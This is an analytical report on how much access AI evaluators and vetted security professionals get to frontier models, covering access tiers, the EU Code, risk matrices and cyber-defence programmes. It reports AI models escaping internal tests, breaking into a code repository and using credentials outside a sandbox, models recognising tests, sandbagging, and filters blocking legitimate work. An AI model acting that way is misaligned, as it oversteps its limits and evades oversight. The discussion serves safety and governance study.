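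In practice the test would rarely be so conclusive. A capable model probably represents what users say about themselves, but finding that information with a classifier would not show that it affects the model's answers. A classifier can also fail because it is too simple to detect information that is there.

Evaluators can also edit activations to look for a model's worst behaviour. In the four-token model, suppose D is a dangerous reply. Its row in the output matrix is (−1, 0), so its logit rises as the first number in h falls. Setting h to (−3, 0) raises D's probability from 0.01 to 0.95. The edit could overstate the danger, because there may be no prompt that produces this h. Evaluators can get a range of estimates by also testing with prompts, which tends to understate the danger because they may not find the worst prompt.

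Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, training data and the developer's own test results, because some problems don't show up in the model. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found images of child abuse that others had overlooked, which they could hardly have discovered by querying a model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives a more favourable account of text-only testing. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because queries test the actual system, work on any type of model and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. Testing the actual system matters because an auditor with the weights but not the filters around them would be testing something that customers never use. The paper also argues that the results are sure to match the system's behaviour in practice,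 but that isn't guaranteed if the model can recognise a test.

Later experiments have supported the case for deeper access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Che and colleagues and by Hofstätter and colleagues showing that attacks on a model's activations or weights can reveal dangerous abilities that prompts miss entirely. It also cites Taylor and colleagues on using activations to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. The evidence comes from open models, and as of January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed one.

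### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues separate three things that people often combine under "access": what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they get. They define three levels, each including everything in the previous one.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Text queries, the model's reasoning, helpful-only and partly trained versions, safety filters on or off | System prompt, outline of the training data, how the safeguards work and perform, brief statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
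| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, choice of sampling method, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Settings for tools and sampling, detailed methods of the developer's tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with the evaluator's own penalty formula, full access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data, full test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

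They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, and AL3 when, for example, the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. They think developers could offer AL2 now without much risk.

More of one kind of access can't fully replace another. A complete description of the training data may not help an evaluator find a backdoor, and an evaluator with one week can't read thousands of pages of transcripts. But log-probabilities, for example, partly make up for a short deadline because they give steadier scores from fewer samples.

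The labels are imprecise. Charnock and colleagues classify a limited view of activations as grey-box access, yet no level below AL3 includes activations. Hurel and colleagues adopted the same three labels in May 2026 but put the system prompt and the model's raw reasoning in AL2 instead of AL1. An evaluator who reports "AL1 access" may or may not have seen the model's raw reasoning.

### What the EU Code asks for

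The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out what access evaluators should get. Independent experts led the drafting to help developers of the most advanced models comply with the EU's AI Act. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they expected these obligations to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that regulators will presume that companies following the Code comply with the Act. However, the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

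Companies that sign the Code agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model before release, in addition to their own tests. Companies are exempt if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. Evaluators must get "adequate access to the model", including, "as appropriate", its activations, gradients, logits and reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also get relevant information and enough computing power and time. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of a minimum that suits most risks and methods.

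After release, companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The Code doesn't list activations or gradients for this stage. Companies also agree not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally not to delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

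The Code doesn't define "adequate", but its glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose", whether through best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. The Code doesn't specify which tests require activations and which require only text. Under the Code, developers should also consider the security risks of deeper access. A developer could therefore offer text alone and argue that anything more would be inappropriate.

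Charnock and colleagues try to fill this gap by matching AL1 to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods. This is their own interpretation, and it may set the minimum too low. The signatories recognise in the Code's introductory principles that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", and the Code requires model evaluations to meet that standard. AL2 would then be the normal requirement. Charnock and colleagues caution that neither best practice nor the state of the art is necessarily enough to comply.

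The standard is also circular, because the Code defines best practice by what developers accept as the best methods. If every developer gives evaluators little access, a developer can meet the standard by doing the same. Developers must describe the access they gave evaluators in a report to the EU's AI Office. This could help, because regulators can at least compare companies.

### What evaluators have received

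Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it in September 2025, two months after the Code appeared. Charnock and colleagues say in one passage that the testers had less than a week and in another that they had one week, which is at most about a quarter of the Code's 20 business days. Outside evaluators of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 also had a week.

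In a week, evaluators can run existing tests and try well-known ways around a model's refusals, but they seldom have time to design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but Apollo was concerned that this might be because the model recognised that it was being tested. Evaluators would need time, and probably access to more than the model's replies, to settle that question.

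METR's work with OpenAI in 2025 went somewhat better. Charnock and colleagues cite it as part of a trend towards longer evaluations that include the model's reasoning, which OpenAI hides from customers. OpenAI also assured METR that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance gives evaluators some context, but they can't check it without seeing the results.

Evaluators have had deeper access to safeguards than to the models. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, several versions of their safety classifiers. They also shared how the safeguards were built, their known weaknesses, content policies and the classifiers' scores. With the scores, a tester can see whether a classifier or the model itself stopped a request, which customers often can't.

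Using public information, Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given evaluators more than 20 business days of access. Some confidential arrangements may be more generous, but developers that want credit for outside testing have good reason to publicise generous access.

### Rating the risks

Developers restrict access partly because evaluators might leak or steal what they see. In a report published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Hurel and colleagues tried to work out which risks each kind of access creates. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, some from AI companies and evaluation organisations. Google supported the project.

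The result is the Access–Risk Matrix, which rates eight kinds of access. A rating is high if the access is a main way to carry out the attack and the attack would be much harder without it. It is medium if the access clearly helps but isn't the main way, and low if it helps only slightly or indirectly. A dash means Hurel and colleagues gave no rating.

| Access to | Model theft | Rebuilding a similar model | Tampering | Safety bypass | Use for harm | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts the job |
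|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and replies | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals (read) | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals (write) | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
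| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and environment | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Queries get a higher rating for safety bypass than reading internals does, even though they give shallower access, because people usually get around safeguards by sending prompts. Reading internals helps an attacker design better prompts, but the attacker still has to send them. Reading internals gets a high rating for theft because it can include copying the weights, whereas a thief with only queries has to rely on distillation.

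This pattern is partly a result of rating each kind of access separately. An evaluator who can read a model's internals can almost always query it too. If we take the higher rating in each column, queries and read access together rate high for both theft and bypass. Adding write access raises the ratings for tampering and use for harm to high as well. So actual evaluations do become riskier as access deepens.

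A high rating also doesn't mean an evaluator adds much risk. Anyone with an ordinary account can try to get around a released model's safeguards, so an evaluator's queries to the same model add little risk. Queries to an unreleased, helpful-only version add more, but they are in the same row.

The row for reading internals is even broader, since it covers both an evaluator who copies all the weights and one who receives a few activations. A developer who relied on the row's high rating for theft might refuse a remote experiment that returned a single number.

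Hurel and colleagues conclude that queries and test results carry the lowest overall risk. But their own ratings suggest that configuration, such as the system prompt, carries less, because it is the only row in their table without a high rating. Their other main conclusion, that write access is the riskiest, fits the table well, since write access has four high ratings, twice as many as any other row.

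They describe the ratings as indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their real examples, such as a Google employee accused of stealing trade secrets and the distillation allegations against DeepSeek, don't involve evaluators. The closest case is the LLaMA leak. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on know-how, because rival companies regularly try to hire them.

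Google's support for the project is relevant because the company would have to grant the access under discussion. In 2021, while lobbying on a draft of the AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code. But the RUSI report recommends protections that match the risk instead of a blanket restriction, so it doesn't read like an argument for refusing access.

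Hurel and colleagues are right to emphasise stolen credentials and access that lasts too long. Both are familiar problems in computer security, and an outsider's account can be a weak point even if the outsider is honest. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access the company had given a contractor.

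### Controls for a two-week evaluation

Hurel and colleagues recommend technical, contractual and procedural controls. The developer is responsible for the technical controls and shares responsibility with the evaluator for the contractual ones and nearly all the procedural ones. To see how these might work together, suppose a developer hires a firm to test whether an unreleased model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The firm has five testers and ten working days, half the time in the Code's example.

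Before the first day, the developer assesses the firm's security and screens the testers. The contract forbids the firm from keeping the model's replies to train another model and requires it to destroy its data afterwards. It also sets a deadline, in hours, for reporting any dangerous ability the testers find, and protects the testers from legal action over research done in good faith. The two sides should finish these preparations while the model is still in training, so that the firm has all ten days for testing.

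On days 1 to 3, each tester queries the model through a personal account protected by a hardware security key. The accounts give access only to the normal and helpful-only versions of the model, including their reasoning. The developer limits the firm to 20,000 requests, enough to ask both versions 500 questions 20 times each. That is about 13 per cent of the smallest request total in Anthropic's distillation accusations of February 2026. The limit makes copying the model harder but not impossible.

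Hurel and colleagues recommend logging evaluators' sessions and reviewing patterns of queries, but under the Code a developer may not store or analyse the prompts and replies without the evaluators' express permission. The rule protects the tests, because a developer that saw the questions could train the model to pass them. As a compromise, the firm could let the developer record the time and size of each request but not its content. The developer would then notice a stolen account sending thousands of requests at night, but not a tester who asked for something outside the agreed subject.

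From days 4 to 7, the testers fine-tune the model on examples from biology to see whether dangerous knowledge emerges. Hurel and colleagues recommend doing this in a sandbox, an isolated environment on the developer's computers. They rate tampering as a high risk of write access, but their table of controls has no entry for it. An obvious precaution is to let the testers change only a separate copy of the model that customers will never use. The developer should delete this copy afterwards, because it may be more dangerous than the original.

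On days 8 and 9, the firm uses the model's activations to investigate whether the model is deliberately underperforming. It submits code that trains a classifier on them, and the developer runs the code remotely and returns only the classifier's accuracy. A secure enclave could hide the test questions from the developer. If the firm needed unrestricted access to the weights, its testers could work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit sites in person.

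The accounts expire automatically on the evening of day 10, and the developer checks that none of them still works. The firm writes its report from the results it has kept and then destroys its transcripts by the agreed date. If the developer later wants the firm to confirm that a problem is fixed, it should open new accounts with a new expiry date instead of leaving the old ones active.

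## Who is trusted with more, and who decides

Evaluators need special access for a few weeks to find out how dangerous a model is, while people who defend computer systems want it for their daily work. An engineer deciding what to fix first might ask a model to show that a flaw lets an intruder take over a server, and an intruder might ask for the same thing in identical words. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic offered vetted security professionals help that their ordinary customers could not get.

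### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

On 10 August 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* introduced two levels of access for security professionals. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that usually screen requests about security. They can use these models to look for vulnerabilities, analyse malicious software, respond to break-ins and check patches.

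Daybreak Red gives separately approved users access to models that OpenAI has trained for more specialised work. This work includes penetration testing, in which a hired team attacks a customer's systems, and exploit validation, or checking whether an attacker could use a flaw.

Individuals and organisations can apply if they do authorised security work. OpenAI verifies their identity, requires legal attestations, restricts what they may use the models for and monitors their accounts. Since 1 September, individual accounts have also needed a hardware security key.

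OpenAI measured how often its models complied with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. Sol completed 1.5 per cent with the usual filters and 2.0 per cent through Blue. Removing the filters made little difference because Sol itself had learned to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a further-trained version of Sol available through Red, completed 95 per cent.

This test measures willingness more than skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but Sol did best on a harder exploit test with a limit of 300 turns. Sol also scored higher on finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports. Users approved for Red therefore get a model that will do the work but is more capable only on some tasks.

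Someone who has passed every check still has text-only access and doesn't get a closer look at how the model works. OpenAI's reference page for developers, *Daybreak Red*, lists text as the only output and marks fine-tuning and embeddings as "not supported".

Other organisations can benefit without joining. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names 16 partners, including IBM, Accenture and Cloudflare, that may use the models on their customers' behalf. Customers receive the findings but not access to the models. The safeguards depend on the job, and Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) points out that no fixed set applies to every contract.

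### Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic began by giving Claude Mythos Preview to a much smaller group, a limited set of partners who would use it for defensive work under the name Project Glasswing. According to the model's system card, Anthropic decided against a general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities. *Expanding Project Glasswing*, also from Anthropic, added that, to the company's knowledge, no developer had yet built strong enough safeguards against misuse of such a model's hacking abilities.

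In June, Anthropic started selling the public a version of Mythos with safeguards, under the name Fable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. When Fable blocks a request about hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI trained a separate model for its most trusted users, whereas Anthropic mainly changes the safeguards around one model.

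In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which now has three tiers. The table draws on the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
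| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

An individual needs a paid account, a government photo ID and a description of their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. To get Red Team access, a small testing firm without the usual accreditations must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show a recent contract, report or client reference. Its security measures must include background checks and company-controlled devices. Every tier prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage, among other things.

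Anthropic tested the tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated attacks, five times each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the safeguards for ordinary customers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense access the model completed four, and with Red Team access it completed 34.

### Testing the case for trust

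Sastry's claim that exposing a model's internals requires a trusted user can be written out as an argument with three premises:

1. Deeper access makes it easier to copy a model or change it in harmful ways.
2. Each misuse does more harm as models become more capable.
3. The deeper the access, the less a developer can do to control it later.

If all three are true, the developer has to establish trust before granting deep access.

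Deeper access makes copying and harmful changes easier if it includes the weights or the ability to edit them, which is why the RUSI report rates write access as so risky. But a user can also become much more dangerous without deeper access. In Anthropic's test, the number of completed attacks rose from none to 34 because the company relaxed its safeguards, not because anyone saw the model's activations. A remote experiment that returns one number from inside a model goes deeper than any chat but gives an attacker almost nothing. A developer who vetted people only by depth of access would therefore screen the researcher running that experiment but not a hacker using the model with relaxed safeguards.

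Text is also enough for distillation. The lowest usage tier for Daybreak Red allows 500 requests and 500,000 tokens a minute. An approved customer could therefore collect 20,000 short exchanges with OpenAI's specialist model in 40 minutes, unless OpenAI noticed and intervened.

A more capable model plausibly makes a single attack more harmful. Glasswing's partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026, and criminals with the same models could presumably have found many of them. But total harm also depends on what defenders do. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that each round of work with newer Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs to find.

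A more capable model could therefore make software safer overall if defenders get it first and fix the flaws they find. This argument is weaker in biology, where Anthropic runs a similar verification programme. A software company can send out a patch within days, but a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute.

A provider can give users deeper access to a model without losing control of it, as long as the provider alone holds the weights. NDIF lets users read and edit activations but can still stop their jobs, and OpenAI can switch off a model that a customer has fine-tuned. Meta, by contrast, lost control of LLaMA when it sent out the weights.

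A provider that hosts a model can close a user's account, but it can't take back a working exploit the user already has. Its ability to notice misuse also depends on the records it keeps. Anthropic normally requires members of its programme to let it retain their data, but organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can join without doing so.

Vetting users before giving them access therefore matters most when the weights leave the developer's computers, or when a single reply could do serious damage before anyone reacts. A text-only service can give such a reply, which is why Daybreak requires vetting even though it reveals nothing about the model's internals.

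### What vetting can't establish

An identity check shows who applicants are, and a certificate shows that they have the right skills, but neither shows what they intend to do. A criminal with a clean record and a job at a testing firm would pass both.

Vetting an organisation also doesn't guarantee that it will protect its access. The outsiders who reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access belonged to a private online forum. They got in on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) reported that they then used it regularly, though not for hacking. Anthropic now requires programme members to use extra login security and to replace access keys at least every seven days,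 which limits how long a stolen key is useful.

Honest users can also lose control of the model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's 5.6 models escaped from internal tests and broke into part of a major online code repository, according to CyberScoop reporting cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of them, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent.

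A penetration tester with permission to attack one company could therefore find that the model has attacked another. OpenAI advises customers to keep security work away from the open internet and to have software review risky actions before the model carries them out. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which introduced the next specialist model in November, emphasises that OpenAI trained the model to stay within the scope researchers set. These measures are useful however trustworthy the customer is.

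Developers can also reduce how many people they need to trust by providing results instead of access. Anthropic lets approved firms do security work for clients if the clients never prompt the model or see its raw output. Its business customers can also use Claude Security, which scans their code with Mythos 5.2, without joining the verification programme. These arrangements resemble Sastry's remote analysis jobs, except that the client learns about its own software rather than the model.

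### When open models are nearly as good

Vetting achieves little if an attacker can download something equally useful. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue for assessing a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what people could already do with existing technology. To estimate it, they recommend specifying the threat, assessing the existing risk and the existing defences, looking for evidence that the model adds to the risk, asking how easily society could defend against the added risk, and finally stating any assumptions and uncertainties. They found that most research on the misuse of open models was too incomplete to establish the marginal risk.

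With Red Team access, Opus 5.5 completed 34 of Anthropic's 50 simulated attacks, or 68 per cent. If a free model with its refusals removed could complete 30, a criminal who got through Anthropic's vetting would gain only 8 percentage points. If it could complete only five, the gain would be 58 points. Opus's result is the same in both cases, so a developer can't work out the marginal risk by testing only its own model.

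Some security researchers complain that Daybreak Blue's limits leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to TechCrunch's reporting in The Vanguard USA.

The complaint is reasonable, but even a few months' lead over open models is valuable to defenders. Glasswing's partners found their 129,000 vulnerabilities in about four months. They also have to fix them before open models catch up, since attackers can use a known flaw until somebody repairs it. This is a reason to make restrictions expire. If open models caught up within six months, keeping a model from ordinary defenders for two years would mostly protect attackers who had already found a substitute.

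Anthropic has widened access quickly. In April it limited Mythos to selected partners. By November, an independent researcher with a paid account could apply for a Mythos model with Defense safeguards and might get an answer in two days.

Marginal risk can also be misleading when every developer compares its model only with a competitor's latest. Each release then adds little risk, but many releases together can add a lot. A developer should therefore also estimate the total risk, even if it can't reduce that risk alone.

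### Ordinary text access and misuse

Critics of tiered access can also point out that ordinary customers already do a lot of harm. The studio that used Claude to run fraudulent dating profiles didn't need exploits or access to the model's activations. Vetting a few thousand security professionals doesn't prevent misuse by the millions of people who can send text to a general model.

Developers can reply that their public models refuse the most dangerous work, and the 50 blocked attacks support that claim. But those tests used complete attacks, which are easier to recognise than a series of harmless-looking questions. Anthropic also lets ordinary customers look for vulnerabilities in source code they own, but ownership would often be hard for a filter to check because an attacker can claim to have written the code.

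Stricter filters would catch more misuse but would also block more legitimate work. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are as robust as before. If customers were making similar requests, more than half of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. Filtering is difficult because, as Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges, the skills that help a team find and repair a flaw also help someone exploit it. Misuse through text is thus a reason to supervise ordinary accounts better, but not to give everyone the unfiltered version.

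### The power of the gatekeeper

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that by June 2026 organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company that gets the best model can find flaws its competitors miss and win their customers. Axios also noted that selective access lets the laboratories keep dangerous abilities from the public while making money from them.

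The rules also favour some defenders over others. Independent researchers can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team tier, however skilled they are. A firm approved to test its own systems needs separate permission to work for clients. The US government takes part in the review for the highest tier, which could be awkward for a foreign electricity company. Governments can also overrule the developer. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, notes that government directives had led to the withdrawal of earlier Fable and Mythos models.

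The developer is well placed to decide who gets more access because it knows the model best and can act quickly. The practical question is how to limit its discretion. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and colleagues (2024) found developers' methods for deciding access ad hoc and opaque. They proposed that each company publish a "responsible access policy". The company would test what its model can do under different kinds of access, assess the risks of different groups of users, and commit in advance to conditions for granting and withdrawing access.

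Anthropic's programme partly fits this proposal. Applicants can read what evidence each tier requires, and those who fail can reapply after seven days. But Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, so the company writes the rules and judges whether somebody has broken them. An outside body that hears appeals would be a sensible check. OpenAI's August announcement lists the types of control but not the evidence an applicant must provide.

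### Protecting critics

Whoever controls access to a model can also exclude people who embarrass them. In late 2023 the artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of film stills. Midjourney banned Southen and did not refund the subscription, according to Marcus and Southen (2024), *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*. The company could argue that Southen had broken its rules, but testing whether a service produces forbidden material often requires asking for it.

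*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two promises to protect such work. Companies would agree not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find, and not to suspend those researchers' accounts. The second promise is necessary because researchers can't do the research without an account, even if they are safe from lawsuits.

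One objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest having an independent party, such as a university, vouch for people, or having companies offer a fair appeal against suspension. Under either arrangement, a company could still stop an attack in progress. A company's legal promise can't stop a prosecutor or another company from acting, and it doesn't help people who were never given access, such as a critic whose application for Daybreak Red fails.

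The EU Code's ban on retaliation gives independent evaluators similar protection, but only if the developer has signed the Code and the evaluators follow its rules. A security firm that used Mythos in its ordinary business and published an unflattering account of the model might not count as an evaluator.

### Permission and practical use

Even people with permission may be unable to use a model. Solaiman and colleagues argued in 2025 that practical access depends on money, equipment, skill and how easy a system is to use. A closed service that is easy to use may therefore reach more people who would misuse it than downloadable weights would.

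Suppose 1,000 people want help writing fraudulent messages. Twenty of them can set up a large open-weight model, while all 1,000 can use a chat website. If the website's safeguards stop 95 per cent of them, 50 still get help, more than twice as many as with the weights. But the weights help fewer people only while they remain hard to use. One of the 20 could turn the model into a simple paid service for the other 980, much as WormGPT's maker did with GPT-J. The chat company can also find some of its 50 fraudsters and close their accounts.

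Defenders face the same practical obstacles. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to search the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system and prepared patches for 948 potential problems. The search cost $1.2 million, according to TechCrunch's account in The Vanguard USA. Few volunteer software projects could pay that, even if OpenAI approved their applications immediately.

OpenAI has promised $1 billion to help security teams. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reports that the initiative gives priority to those with few resources, including water systems, local governments and community banks. It offers them training and technical assistance as well as access. They will probably need that help, because a small water company that receives a list of 200 vulnerabilities still has to find somebody who can fix them.
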